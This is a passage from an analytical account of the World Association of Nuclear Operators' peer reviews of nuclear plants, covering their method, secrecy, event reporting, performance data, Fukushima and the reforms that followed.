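In the second week the station's maintenance manager, the reviewer's counterpart, objects to the note about the camera. He says the procedure allows the camera there because of the radiation level and shows her the page, so the team drops the note. But interviews confirm the rest. Planners often assign one technician to jobs that need two, and supervisors are seldom in the plant.

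The team now writes an area for improvement, stating that workers do not always make independent checks on safety equipment, giving the supporting facts, and explaining what could go wrong. An "exit representative", who joins in the final week, makes sure the team understands and agrees on what it will tell the host. The team leader softens any blunt wording.

In the 2003 version, the leader and the exit representative finish the report three to five weeks later. The leader then presents it to the host's chief executive and station manager. The report also lists things the station does unusually well, which WANO can pass on to other members.

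The station must answer in writing. WANO recommends that the reply state the gap, its driver (the reason it exists), the action and the result. Here the gap is the missed checks, and the driver is thin staffing together with absent supervisors. The action is to put a second technician in every such work plan and to have supervisors watch a sample of checks each week. For the result, the station will count how often workers do the watched checks properly and how many valves turn up in the wrong position. WANO wants actions that lead to results, not to more investigations or data collection.

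In 2003 the leader of a review usually returned for the follow-up 12 to 18 months later. WANO now plans it for two years after the review. In the invented case, the follow-up team finds that the station's own technicians make the check but many contractors still do not, so the problem stays open.

For a running plant, the review has no other automatic consequences. At a new unit, the timing gives the review more force, because WANO expects the operator to fix any weakness that seriously threatens safety before loading fuel or first starting the reactor. But the operator or the national regulator still decides whether to delay the start.

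### Where the method is weak

Reviewers can mistake how things are done at home for the only safe way. Wahlström and colleagues heard of team members who held very strong opinions about a practice that was merely unfamiliar to them. WANO's training covered this problem, and reviewers from different countries can correct one another, but much still depends on the leader's tact. The researchers also saw the opposite danger, that a reviewer might drop a valid point to avoid conflict.

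Later evidence suggests that WANO's finding about written procedures at Paks reflected a real weakness. In November 1992, nine months after WANO's review, an IAEA team went through the plant's own records of past faults and found that staff had sometimes acted against written instructions or without any. These records are better confirmation than another visitor's opinion, because visitors from plants with thick rule books might well have said the same about any plant in Eastern Europe.

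More fundamentally, reviewers have no agreed theory of what makes a plant safe. They start from what they see, and each relies on a personal sense of what leads to trouble, usually formed by incidents at their own plant. This lets them notice things that no checklist would contain, but it also makes it hard to say what should count as an observation or to show that a particular habit threatens safety. Wahlström and colleagues wanted WANO to spell out the conditions for safe work, as a plant's technical specifications do for its equipment.

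The present objectives go some way towards this, since they describe good work in 43 areas of running a station. But they do not specify how much each area contributes to the risk of an accident, or which combination of small failings is dangerous. Reviewers must use their own judgement on both when they ask "so what?", and two good teams could therefore produce different lists for the same plant.

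The researchers also found that many people at host plants regarded the review as a chore, and warned that it could become an empty exercise if a plant had agreed to it only under pressure from other members. Part of the problem was duplication, since the IAEA reviewed plants too. In 1998 WANO and the IAEA were trying to keep their reviews of any one plant at least two years apart, because each took so much of the staff's time.

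WANO now advises new units to set up a dedicated team to prepare for the review about 18 months before the reviewers arrive. Two or three people assess each area, and senior managers then question the head of each department in a kind of rehearsal. If the preparation leads the station to find and fix its own faults, it may do more good than the visit. But the declared aim is a review with no serious findings, and a station can also get closer to that by coaching its staff. Even in 2003, some plants assessed themselves beforehand partly to reduce the number of observations. The researchers foresaw a time when plants would know the usual questions so well that the reviews turned up very little.

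Some findings keep coming back. WANO's staff confirmed this to the researchers and had no clear view of how to stop it. Sometimes a finding is too abstract for workers to connect with their daily jobs, and sometimes managers are overwhelmed by more urgent work. The hardest cases come from a conflict inside the organisation that has no satisfactory solution. The invented station, for instance, would have to take its second technician away from another job.

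The four-part reply seems to address the first of these problems, because the host must name a cause and a measure of success, but it cannot increase the number of technicians. Outsiders do not see the reports, so they cannot tell whether findings recur less often than they did in 2003.

The reviews can still find new problems. Valeri Grishin, who planned maintenance shutdowns at the South Ukraine station, said that a review there had highlighted several important problems that the plant had believed were well under control, such as keeping stray objects out of equipment. A plant would struggle to get this kind of benefit from its own staff. The praise comes from one manager, though, and Wahlström and colleagues, who thought well of the reviews overall, did not measure their effect on safety.

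### Why the reports are secret, and who pays for it

Wahlström and colleagues considered confidentiality one of the method's crucial requirements because people at a plant speak less frankly if outsiders may read the result. INPO gives much the same reason. The researchers compared WANO's reviews with those of the IAEA, which governments arrange and whose results often become public in some form. They thought this tended to make the IAEA's reports "quite diplomatic". WANO's leaders also polish their wording, but it only has to be acceptable to the people who run the plant.

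Peter Prozesky, who became WANO's chief executive in 2016, gave Nuclear Engineering International a second argument for secrecy. He said WANO's reports are deliberately hard-hitting because they concentrate on how far a plant falls short of excellence, while national regulators make sure that it meets the minimum standard. On this view the public loses little by not seeing the reports, since they might criticise a plant that meets legal safety requirements.

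That is reasonable where the regulator is strong, but WANO also works in countries where it is not. Hungary was still building up its regulator when the first team came to Paks. According to the Republic of Hungary, parliament did not pass the law that declared the Hungarian Atomic Energy Authority organisationally and financially independent, and gave it the power to impose fines, until 1996. People who lived downwind of Paks in 1992, in Hungary or abroad, would have had good reason to want to see WANO's report. A host may now share its results with its regulator, within WANO's rules, but does not have to.

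Secrecy also lets companies choose what the public hears. WANO once examined how the Paks plant and its parent company, MVM, worked together. According to Daily News Hungary's *MVM*, the company then announced that the report had found everything in order regarding safe operation, and that the group had paid for the necessary safety improvements. The announcement may well be accurate, but if WANO's reports are as hard-hitting as Prozesky says, this one probably also contained some criticism, and readers of the announcement could not find out.

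WANO keeps review results on a website for members and tells them about problems and good practices that may apply elsewhere. Other operators can therefore learn from a review, but neighbours, journalists and independent researchers mostly cannot. This is also why evidence about whether the reviews prevent accidents is so limited.

The researchers thought WANO might publish some summary information and keep the details private. They also warned against anything that looked like a public ranking, which could lead plants to compete over their results instead of discussing them. Since Fukushima, WANO has given each reviewed plant a numerical rating, but it keeps the ratings confidential too. José Gago, who succeeded Mitchell as chairman in 2025, told World Nuclear News that the debate about WANO's low public profile would surely return, but that he did not expect a change.

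### Keeping watch between reviews

A plant can get worse quickly after a good review if experienced managers leave, budgets shrink, or a long shutdown for repairs exhausts the staff. Before Fukushima, WANO aimed to review each plant every six years, and it now does so every four, with the follow-up visit in the middle. Shorter intervals help, but they take more of the host's and the reviewers' time, and a team that comes every four years still sees the plant for only two weeks out of about two hundred.

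WANO has therefore added continuous monitoring to its reviews. In 2023 it introduced a set of services built around digital tools, which are meant to show each plant's current performance and where it is heading, according to WANO's *Our history*. Mitchell told World Nuclear News that this was an "evolutionary change" from relying mainly on one big review every few years to more regular contact. He expected the new system to be fully in place by the end of 2025.

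WANO's *Overview of services* sets out the four-year cycle. WANO follows a plant's results through what it calls enhanced performance monitoring. Its experts discuss the results at a Collegial Review Meeting to check that they have identified the plant's weaknesses correctly and to decide how much attention it needs. They then present their conclusions to the plant's managers at an Executive Review Meeting. A plant that is doing well gets light contact, while one in decline gets more help, which may include a visit from specialists in its weak area. The full peer review remains the main assessment of the plant, and the monitoring tracks what happens afterwards.

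This should help with some of the problems that Wahlström and colleagues described. A finding is less likely to recur unnoticed if someone asks about it every few months, and WANO can send its limited number of experienced people where they are most useful. INPO varies the visits between its full reviews in the same way.

But monitoring relies largely on data from the plants, and WANO's members have not always been forthcoming about their own mistakes. Some weaknesses don't show up in data until they cause trouble. In the invented example, every check was signed, so the station's records would have looked perfect, but the reviewer found the problem because she was standing next to the pump.

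## Two decades to reach every plant, 1992 to 2011

The pilot at Paks gave WANO a working method, but reviews stayed voluntary for almost twenty years. WANO therefore set targets and relied on pressure from other members to bring in reluctant stations. By the end of 2009 it had reviewed every commercial station in the world, but figures it disclosed in 2011 show that members were still taking part unevenly.

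### Coverage by invitation

WANO carried out four reviews in 1992 and four more in 1993. *Update on WANO* (Pate, 2002) gives running totals of 24 in 1995, 84 in 1998 and 161 in 2001. The world had about 200 stations, a few of which had already hosted a second review. In 1998 WANO expected to have reviewed nearly 40 per cent of its members' sites by the end of the year. Wahlström and colleagues put the share at half by early 2000, and Pate told the NRC that it reached 62 per cent that year, above the goal of 50 per cent.

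In 1999 WANO challenged its members to have every plant host a peer review by 2005. In May 2002 Pate was confident that they would meet the deadline, because 93 per cent of plants had either hosted a review or scheduled one. According to the World Nuclear Association, they did not finish until 2009.

The total also lumps together rather different experiences. In the United States, about one in four of INPO's inspections doubled as a WANO review, with several foreigners added to the team. EDF ran its own internal reviews, and the German utilities did something similar. To accommodate these programmes, WANO aimed for each station to have some outside review at least every three years and a WANO review at least every six. A station with no national programme depended on WANO for both.

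In August 2011 George Felgate, then WANO's managing director, told a summer school in Oxford that 21 stations, or roughly one in ten, had missed the six-year goal (Felgate 2011, *Post-Fukushima WANO*). Some had gone 10 to 13 years between reviews. A station that hosted a team in 1997 and not again until 2009 still counted towards the milestone, though most of its managers could have changed in between.

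Members could also decline a grade like INPO's. In 2002 only about a quarter of WANO's member countries asked for one after a review.

### Event reports and silent units

Since a review comes every few years at best, WANO relies on event reports to spread lessons between reviews. An operator that has had a fault or near-accident writes an account and sends it to its regional centre. The centre's staff check that it is clear and complete, then distribute it to all members. If other plants may need to act at once, the operator sends a short notification first and a full analysis of the causes later. A member or a centre can also combine several similar events in one report.

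WANO writes a Significant Operating Experience Report (SOER) for the most serious lessons, which sets out what members should do. It published the first in August 1998. An SOER carries the same weight as a recommendation from a peer review.

All of this depends on operators reporting events. At WANO's general meeting in Budapest in October 2005, its chairman, William Cavanaugh, asked every plant for at least one report a year. His rule of thumb, according to Nuclear Engineering International, was that a plant should report any event it would have wanted to hear about if it had happened elsewhere first. By 2011 the goal was one report per unit per year. Felgate said that reporting had risen steadily, but that about 30 of the world's roughly 440 units sent none. WANO calls these silent units. Its chief executive, Prozesky, still came across some in 2017, according to EPRI Journal's *Advancing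 Safety in a Growing, Interconnected Fleet* (2017).

Felgate gave no reasons for their silence. Besides embarrassment, one plausible reason is that a plant's engineers have to investigate the event and write it up for foreigners, which benefits only other plants because the engineers already know the lesson.

Managers may also fear publicity. A small water leak once delayed a start-up at Chubu Electric Power's Hamaoka plant in Japan by 17 hours, and newspapers gave it whole pages because the company had not announced it immediately. Chubu responded by putting almost all its operating information online, and the next leak got only a few column inches. WANO's promise of confidentiality may reassure nervous managers, but it does not get the public used to minor faults.

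Some plants may not know what to report. At Thorp, a British plant for reprocessing spent fuel, 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel leaked into a containment area over several months before anyone noticed. The staff thought of Thorp as a first-class plant and had not done the routine checks that would have revealed the leak. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Update on the Use of International Operating Experience Feedback* (2015), which reviews how regulators share such lessons, says that an international system cannot work well without good national ones. Governments run their own reporting system in parallel with WANO's. The textbook *Nuclear Safety* notes that countries' contributions to the governments' system are often out of proportion to the number of plants they have. It attributes this to "local organization problems", which could also explain why some units report nothing to WANO.

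The goal of one report a year was crude, because the operator of a unit with twenty faults could meet it by reporting only the least embarrassing one.

Reports are also of little use if nobody acts on them. Madden, of WANO's London office, admitted in 1998 that most engineers handling them were overwhelmed by paperwork, and WANO began to pick out the most important events for wide attention. Yet Felgate disclosed that 62 per cent of the most important events of 2010 were directly related to experience already on file. In an earlier case, WANO's leaders in 2003 counted a leak from the reactor vessel's lid seal at Sizewell B in England among the industry's severe incidents, but in 2009 WANO had to issue a report about an unrecognised leak at the same joint on a reactor vessel.

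Better reading would not necessarily have prevented all the events in the 62 per cent figure, because with hindsight almost any fault resembles something in a large enough archive, and Felgate did not say how close the resemblance had to be. But regulators had the same worry. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency questioned whether plants used lessons in proportion to their importance for safety, and named the lack of follow-up information as a main weakness of existing systems. Someone who sends in a report may never learn whether another plant changed anything because of it.

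### Who lagged, and why

Felgate did not name the 21 stations or the silent units, or say which regions they were in. Pate had been just as discreet in 2002, when he mentioned "the very small number of members whose participation is minimal" and said that some regional centres needed more resources and more experienced staff.

A few clues bear on which region had the most overdue stations, but they are not enough to identify it. The Moscow centre's members were slow to start attending WANO's seminars, but by 2001 attendance in every region was roughly in line with its number of reactors. In 2011 Felgate said that "most" regions carried out follow-up visits, so at least one did not do so consistently. Nuclear Engineering International reported in 1998 that Atlanta had increased its staff dramatically and that Paris was about to expand, but mentioned no such growth in Moscow or Tokyo.

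Reviews were scarce because WANO had few staff. Before Fukushima, it had about 130 people to run all its programmes worldwide, or roughly 0.3 per reactor. Many were on loan from members, and in 2005 Cavanaugh wanted them to stay for three years instead of one so that WANO could make better use of what they learned.

Language further reduced the supply of reviewers. Pate described a review at Finland's Loviisa station, which has Russian-designed reactors. Nine or ten of the roughly 16 reviewers came from the Moscow centre's region, and about 12 spoke Russian, so the team worked in Russian and had everything translated into English. Wahlström and colleagues thought interpreters made a review slow and cumbersome. A region with few experienced people who spoke the host's language could therefore do fewer good reviews, and it also had difficulty helping a plant afterwards. INPO regularly sent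 staff to troubled American stations, but Pate conceded that WANO did little of this, because a region would have to find helpers who shared the plant's language and culture.

Money also mattered, because WANO relied on subscriptions, and Madden said it felt the effects when its members came under economic pressure. State ownership is another possible explanation, since a ministry or state company may care less about an overdue review than a firm with an insurer to satisfy. But WANO published no figures by type of owner, and EDF, a state utility, reviewed its own plants regularly.

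Secrecy made it easier to fall behind, because an operator whose station was years overdue for review did not have to explain the delay to the public. WANO did not open its general meeting to journalists until 1997, as The Japan Times' *Concerns over safety of nuclear power increasing* (1997) reported.

The board did once look outside for help. Early in Pate's chairmanship, which began in 1997, a review team found what he called "some really troublesome situations" at Unit 3 of Chernobyl, which was still running. The board asked the Ukrainian operator to give the IAEA a summary of the report, and it informed the safety representatives of the G7 governments. US Vice President Al Gore then wrote to Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, to encourage improvements. WANO could therefore bring governments into a dispute with a member, but it had findings to pass on only because the plant had let the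 reviewers in. It would have had none from a member that kept putting off its review.

### The warnings in Berlin

Taking part did not guarantee safety either. When 380 executives from 34 countries met in Berlin in October 2003 for WANO's general meeting, the chairman of its Paris centre, Rolf Gullberg, opened with a list of recent severe incidents. Nuclear Engineering International's *Good is not good enough* reproduces the eight entries, which include the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse, falsified data at Sellafield in Britain and at the Japanese utility Tepco, and damaged fuel at Paks.

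Paks had been an active member since it hosted the first review. On 10 April 2003, fuel in a cleaning tank outside the reactor lost its cooling and was severely damaged. The cause was essentially the poor design and operation of the cleaning equipment. Ales John, who chaired the Moscow centre, told the meeting that the plant had relied too heavily on a prominent contractor and lacked independent supervision.

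Davis-Besse had appeared to be performing even better. For a decade it had regularly ranked among the best 10 or 15 American plants, and in 2001 it produced 99.7 per cent of its possible output. Robert Saunders, who spoke for its owner, said this success had made managers and employees arrogant. The industry had known for years that plants of its type were prone to the cracks that led to the corrosion. Staff also had to change the filters in a radiation monitor daily instead of monthly, and explained that away as well. Philippsburg in Germany had started up with the wrong concentration of boron in its water. A valve there had given trouble in 2000, and nobody had learned from it. The plant's representative blamed 17 years of successful operation, during which the staff had lost touch with how others worked.

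Maeda, by then WANO's chairman, warned of a "loss of motivation to learn from others", and of companies neglecting safety culture as they cut costs in newly deregulated electricity markets. Sig Berg, the managing director, had looked for common causes of such incidents and found that plants had put up with long-standing equipment faults and pressure to keep producing, and that managers had lost sight of the overall picture. The deadliest cause, he said, was believing that a plant was still performing well when it no longer was.

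WANO (2003) printed a blunter version in its newsletter for members. Mike Harrison, a manager at Sizewell B, wrote that any plant with ten or more good years behind it was probably now at risk. This goes further than the evidence, because most plants had good figures by 2003, so most incidents were likely to happen at such plants, and Harrison did not compare them with weaker ones. The cases prove that a good record and an active membership were not enough to prevent incidents. WANO told its review teams to look harder for overconfidence and prepared guidance on how to make operating decisions.

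British Energy, which ran eight nuclear stations, knew by contrast that it was doing badly. It chose to host WANO reviews every three years, and in 2001 it became the first company outside North America to invite a review of its headquarters. David Gilchrist, who ran its power stations, said the areas needing improvement were "just about everything". When the reviewers returned two years later, the company had plans in place, but he called its progress "unacceptably slow". The company was also close to insolvency. The reviewers had correctly identified its problems, but they could not supply the money or management needed to fix them.

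These problems continued after the warnings. In a later IAEA address, the speaker said that events were still recurring and reviewers were still making the same recommendations. The speaker also shared Cavanaugh's concern that not all senior executives took safety seriously enough. In 2011 Felgate, too, listed repeated areas for improvement as a concern.

### What the performance figures can prove

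Berg had also asked the Berlin meeting whether WANO had prevented events and made a difference. Its best evidence was its database of performance figures. Pate's figures for the first decade show a large improvement:

| Worldwide figure | 1990 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy that units were able to supply, as a share of the maximum | 77.2% | 86.1% |
| Radiation dose to all workers, per unit (man-sieverts) | 1.74 | 0.83 |
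| Industrial accident rate | 1.04 | 0.23 |
| Combined index, median unit | 73.9 | 95.3 |
| Combined index, lowest quarter | 42.5 | 78.9 |

The combined index is a weighted total of several indicators. The lowest quarter of units gained the most, and their distance from the median fell from about 31 points to 16.

Felgate gave a less positive account in 2011, saying that performance had levelled off over the previous five years and that the gap between the best and worst quarters of plants had not closed. His account and Pate's can both be true, because a gap can narrow without closing and the two men compared the worst plants with different groups. But Felgate's account does mean that after nearly twenty years of reviews, some plants still performed clearly worse than the leaders.

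The levelling-off is weak evidence against WANO. Reactors have to stop for refuelling and repairs, so their output cannot rise for ever. An NRC commissioner had already pointed out in 2002 that the curves were flattening. The American industry's index rose from 76 per cent in 1998 to 92 per cent in 2003 and then stayed there, even though INPO was still inspecting every station frequently. More WANO reviews might not have kept the world's figures rising either.

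The earlier rise is just as hard to credit to WANO. About half of the lowest quarter's gain came between 1990 and 1994, when WANO had completed only 15 reviews. Its exchange visits and the shared figures may have helped in those years, but the reviews cannot have done much at the roughly 90% of stations that had not yet hosted one.

Other influences also affected the results throughout. More than a quarter of the world's reactors were American, so the worldwide figures partly reflect what INPO and the NRC achieved at home. Regulators elsewhere demanded new equipment and better training after Chernobyl. Deregulation gave owners a stronger motive to raise output, but it also tempted them to cut costs. The group of reactors changed too. The index covered 373 units for 1990 and 428 for 2001, and the average improves whenever an old, unreliable unit closes. Madden said in 1998 that the improvement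 was "not solely due to WANO".

Individual cases have the same weakness. After its standards slipped, the Darlington plant in Canada began hosting reviews every two years instead of every three, and sent staff to review leading plants abroad. It counted 111 events caused by human error in 2000 and six in 2004. The plant's managers credited WANO with helping, but they had also improved communication between departments, promoted self-checking and set up a committee to push the changes through.

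The figures may not be entirely reliable either. Meserve, the NRC's chairman, told Pate that foreign regulators suspected some plants of manipulating their indicators. Pate replied that WANO compared plants with one another, sometimes checked the data during reviews, and had found errors but no sign of deliberate misreporting. Even accurate figures mostly measure how smoothly a plant runs, which is only loosely related to the risk of a rare disaster. Davis-Besse, for example, reported nearly perfect output while acid was corroding through the lid of its reactor.

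WANO could in principle have run a better test, because stations had their first reviews at different times over 17 years. It could have checked whether each station improved faster after its review than similar stations that were still waiting. The comparison would still have needed care, because the early volunteers were probably better managed than the stations that delayed. Outsiders could not easily make this comparison, since WANO shared the figures for individual plants only with its members.

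## Fukushima and the attempt to make reviews binding, 2011 to 2016

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 off the east coast of Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi station off from the electricity grid. Its emergency diesel generators started, but 41 minutes later the first of seven tsunami waves arrived. The highest reached 14 to 15 metres, while the owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared the station for a tsunami of about 6. Seawater flooded generators and switchgear, and five of the six units lost the alternating current that drives their main cooling pumps. Fuel melted in three reactors, hydrogen exploded in three reactor buildings, and more than 140,000 people had to leave their homes. These figures come from INPO's report on the accident, Willard (2012).

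WANO's members had founded it to prevent another Chernobyl, and its reviewers had reached the world's last unreviewed nuclear station little more than a year before. In August 2011 its managing director, George Felgate, asked a summer school in Oxford what the root cause of the Fukushima accident was and whether WANO had failed. His slide comparing three major accidents gave "training" as the root cause of Three Mile Island, "safety culture" as that of Chernobyl, and two question marks for Fukushima. He asked the next year's class the same questions, and the slide still had the question marks.

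### What reviewers had seen at TEPCO

TEPCO had admitted outside reviewers before the accident. Its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) counts their reviews, excluding follow-up visits. WANO had reviewed Fukushima Daiichi twice, the neighbouring Fukushima Daini station once and the company's third station, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, twice, as well as the head office. The Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI), the Japanese industry's own body, had visited each Fukushima station twice. The IAEA had visited Fukushima Daini and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa but never Daiichi.

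The reviewers' findings were mainly about operations, maintenance and radiation control. TEPCO dealt with each one, but the lessons stayed within the department concerned. Some review or audit was always going on, and staff felt the follow-up inspections got in the way of their normal work. They seem to have tried to avoid findings instead of learning from them. Wahlström and colleagues had warned in 2003 that reviews could become an empty exercise of this kind.

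The findings also reflected the scope of the reviews. According to the World Nuclear Association, the reviews had focused on how people ran a plant, not on its design or site. Neither emergency preparedness nor severe accident management was yet a core area. Felgate conceded that WANO had concentrated on preventing accidents and paid less attention to limiting their damage.

WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, had been franker in an interview with the journal *Nature* in April. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011), he said that the industry had been overconfident, and that WANO had applied the lessons of earlier disasters to how reactors were run but not to how they were designed. He also said that safety reviews often assumed an accident at only one reactor on a site; at Daiichi, three melted down within days.

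TEPCO had several warnings that water could disable the station. In 1991 seawater leaked from a corroded pipe at Unit 1 into an emergency diesel generator room and disabled the generator. In 1999 floodwater entered the Blayais station in France, and European operators greatly strengthened their plants against extreme natural events. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that Japanese operators knew about Blayais and that TEPCO "could and should have upgraded" Daiichi. In 2008 preliminary simulations suggested that TEPCO had seriously underestimated the tsunami risk. The company did not follow them up, and reported them to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

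TEPCO also knew how to build a less vulnerable plant. From Unit 6 onwards, it gave each group of safety systems its own emergency power equipment. It left the older units as they were, apparently because staff thought converting them would cost far too much. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept running after the tsunami and supplied enough power to save Units 5 and 6.

### Gaps or failure

In its official response in October 2011, WANO said the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but had revealed gaps in its work on emergency preparedness, severe accidents, on-site fuel storage and, to some extent, design (World Nuclear News, *Moves to strengthen WANO*).

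There is a reasonable case for this. Estimating the height of a future tsunami takes earthquake specialists and computer models, and visiting plant managers could not have done it in two weeks. The regulator, whose job it was, did no better. An IAEA team concluded that Japan had underestimated the hazard at several sites, according to *Japan underestimated tsunami threat at Fukushima, U.N. experts say* (Los Angeles Times, 2011). INPO's investigators, who worked with WANO, found that both Fukushima stations had been in good condition on the morning of the earthquake. They also found that many other stations around the world had been about equally ready for a severe accident, so a review team would have had little reason to single Daiichi out.

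But that last point also counts against WANO, because if most operators have neglected the same danger, visitors from other plants are likely to overlook it too. And some operators had not neglected flooding. French engineers had known since 1999 what a flood could do to safety equipment, and a reviewer from EDF could have asked where Daiichi kept its generators and how high the water would have to rise to reach them.

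WANO's founders had left design out on purpose, partly because including it would have made agreement harder, so the word "gaps" wrongly suggests an oversight. More importantly, part of the problem was well within WANO's remit, since it had circulated event reports for two decades so that operators could learn from incidents like the one at Blayais. At the end of the 2011 slides, Felgate asked whether the industry should have been better prepared. The slides listed earlier cases, including Blayais, a 1993 flood at the Cooper plant in the United States, the 2004 tsunami at Madras in India, large grid blackouts in Brazil and North America, and the 2007 earthquake at TEPCO's own Kashiwazaki-Kariwa station.

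So WANO failed at a task it had set itself, which was to turn one operator's bad experience into precautions at another's plant. The information about Blayais reached Japan, but nobody at WANO made sure that TEPCO used it. TEPCO's failure was much worse, because it also had the 2008 simulations and could have acted on them without anyone's permission.

### The questions sent out on 17 March

WANO's first response was quick. Six days after the tsunami it issued a Significant Operating Experience Report, SOER 2011-2, to all its members. Each plant had to check four things:

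- whether it could cope with conditions worse than its designers had assumed
- whether it could manage a station blackout, meaning the loss of all alternating current
- whether it could deal with flooding from inside or outside the plant
- whether an earthquake might knock out the equipment it would need against fires and floods

The answers were due in London by 13 May. According to World Nuclear News' *Accident mitigation* (2011), every plant in the world met the deadline except the two at Fukushima. Felgate showed the summer school the most common problems and the number of times each had come up:

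| Problem reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Equipment needed in an earthquake has no seismic rating | 218 |
| Procedures need writing, revising or putting into use | 203 |
| Severe-accident equipment is in the wrong place or poorly stored | 151 |
| Maintenance routines need creating or revising | 88 |
| The plant needs modifications before staff can carry out all their severe-accident plans | 80 |
| Equipment that should be ready for use is missing or does not work | 79 |
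| Training needs creating, revising or carrying out | 72 |

These add up to 891, or about two for every reactor in the world. The figures are rough, because the plants assessed themselves and a missing manual counts as much as a broken pump, but they support INPO's view that Daiichi was far from unusual. Some of them also reflect badly on WANO. Its reviewers had been looking at maintenance and training since 1992, but had evidently not looked closely enough at the equipment that plants kept for the worst emergencies.

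The response rate is striking because about 30 units were still sending WANO no event reports. Fear probably explains much of the difference. WANO had also asked specific questions and set a deadline, so its London office could see exactly who had not replied, whereas operators send event reports only when they decide that something is worth reporting.

WANO issued two more SOERs on Fukushima in 2011, one about cooling used fuel and one about long power cuts. By 2012 it had a routine for following up such reports. Members had to act urgently and tell WANO what they had done and what was still missing. WANO sent all members an analysis of the replies so that plants could compare themselves, and review teams then checked the results on site.

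An incident in South Korea in February 2012 showed why checks were needed. Unit 1 of the Kori station was shut for refuelling when a human error cut off its outside power. One emergency generator was out of service for maintenance and the other failed to start. The unit had no alternating current for 12 minutes and no cooling for 19, and the temperature of the reactor water rose from 37°C to 58°C. The station manager hid the incident from the regulator and the company's head office. The previous spring, Kori had answered WANO's questions about this kind of blackout. When the IAEA surveyed the staff in May 2012, only 23 per cent answered positively when asked whether safety was the overriding priority in everything they did.

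### The commission and its reforms

On 30 March 2011 WANO's governing board set up a Post-Fukushima Commission to decide what the association should change. Tom Mitchell, chief executive of Ontario Power Generation in Canada, chaired it. Its 14 members included executives from Russia, Ukraine, China, France, Germany, South Korea, the United States and Japan, but nobody from TEPCO. Nearly all ran or had run nuclear companies, so they knew what operators would accept, but the commission had no regulator or independent critic to ask for more.

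WANO had reorganised itself a year earlier. Until 2010 each country had one ordinary voting member, according to World Nuclear News' *Changes for international nuclear safety*. After that, any company that owned or operated a nuclear plant could join in its own right, and existing members had to reapply. The board also took in more chief executives, including the most influential one in each region. This made it easier for the commission to get a decision. The board approved the commission's recommendations on 23 October 2011, and the members backed them unanimously at a meeting in Shenzhen, China, two days later. WANO turned them into 12 projects.

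The main change for most stations was that WANO would review them every four years instead of six, with a follow-up visit halfway through. *Safety is the Staff of Life* (2013), from the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom, reported that the shorter cycle would take effect in 2015. Reviews by INPO, or by the stronger Japanese body that replaced JANTI, could count towards the four-year cycle if WANO judged them equivalent to its own.

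WANO also made head-office reviews compulsory. Every member had to host one by the end of 2017 and another every six years after that. The reviewers look at how a company governs and monitors its plants, and at its staffing and communications. Reviews can be quite small. Armenia's operator expected six experts for ten days for its second, in May 2019 (Armenian NPP, *The WANO Moscow Center Conducts a Corporate Peer Review at the “HAEK”*, 2019). Regaldo (2013), in *Nuclear Safety & Reliability through International Cooperation*, told an IAEA conference that TEPCO was due for a review in the autumn of 2013 that would include its safety culture. An earlier head-office review, before the accident, had not led TEPCO to deal with the tsunami risk.

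Review teams began to cover emergency preparedness in April 2013, and WANO added severe accidents and the storage of used fuel. Design was harder to add, and when the journalist Will Dalrymple interviewed WANO's new leaders in mid-2013, he found that they had still not decided what to examine. WANO eventually compromised on a "design-informed" review, in which teams use information about a plant's design without judging the design itself (WANO, 2015).

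Other projects dealt with emergencies as they happened. Under a new support plan, WANO would collect requests for expert help from the affected plant and coordinate the response within 72 hours. It also began sending chief executives a short, factual account of any incident likely to make the news, and had sent 15 by 2015.

All this required more people. WANO had 170 staff in 2011, by Dalrymple's count, and expected nearly 400 by 2014. The World Nuclear Association described an increase from 0.3 to 0.8 staff per reactor, and noted that WANO's fees were still only about 5 per cent of what a typical utility paid for insurance. Ken Ellis, the new managing director, wanted a balance between permanent employees and people on two-year loans from members, because too many loans meant constant turnover.

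### A number for every plant

Few member countries had asked for a grade while it was optional, but from 1 September 2014 every member with a power reactor had to accept one. The scale runs from 1 to 5, like INPO's, and the member's chief executive receives the grade in confidence.

Peter Prozesky, who took over from Ellis in 2016, told Nuclear Engineering International that this was a "hard measure of performance" and a significant step towards holding members accountable. It does make a poor review harder to dismiss, because an executive can dispute 15 listed weaknesses one at a time but would struggle to present a poor score such as 4 out of 5 to a board as a success.

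The number has less force than an INPO grade, which other chief executives hear and an insurer uses to set its charges. WANO has no such link with insurers. Prozesky said that chief executives at the 2017 general meeting shared the industry's performance very openly and that this put pressure on the laggards, but he did not say whether the executives saw one another's ratings.

The rating also has a technical flaw. According to WANO's account in Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), it measures a plant's safety "relative to the rest of the worldwide nuclear industry", so a plant could score well while sharing a weakness with most others. INPO's finding that Daiichi was about as ready for a severe accident as many other stations suggests that this danger is real.

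### What the sanctions amounted to

The World Nuclear Association's summary of the reforms says there would be "sanctions to apply for non-compliance" but does not name any, and none of the 12 projects that followed was a penalty. Before the vote in Shenzhen, Felgate had spoken of greater accountability and of WANO doing more to make sure that members kept their commitments.

Stricker (2012), in *Lessons learned WANO action to improve Nuclear Safety*, called WANO "a voluntary organisation" but listed 15 obligations for every member. These include hosting reviews of their plants and head offices, supplying staff, reporting complete and accurate performance figures, and acting on the recommendations in SOERs. He mentioned no consequence for a member that failed to meet them.

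His list and the World Nuclear Association's account together give the steps that WANO can take when a plant does not improve:

1. The review team presents its findings at an exit meeting, which the member's chief executive has to attend.
2. A team returns to check progress, normally after two years.
3. If the plant has not acted, WANO makes further visits and writes special reports.
4. WANO and the chief executives of other members tell the company that it must do better. Members have agreed to accept such advice.
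5. WANO confronts the company's board.

The first two steps are routine. WANO does not publish how often it has gone further, so outsiders cannot tell whether confronting a board has ever led a company to change its position. WANO appealed to outsiders over Chernobyl's Unit 3 in the late 1990s, but that was before the reforms, and governments rather than WANO had the means to press Ukraine.

Suspension and expulsion are not on either list, and there is no publicly known case of WANO using them to punish a member. INPO can threaten suspension because an insurer and a regulator back it, but an operator expelled from WANO could keep running its reactors. WANO would lose access to the plant, and the other members would face the same risk but know less about it. They could also no longer claim that every commercial operator in the world belongs.

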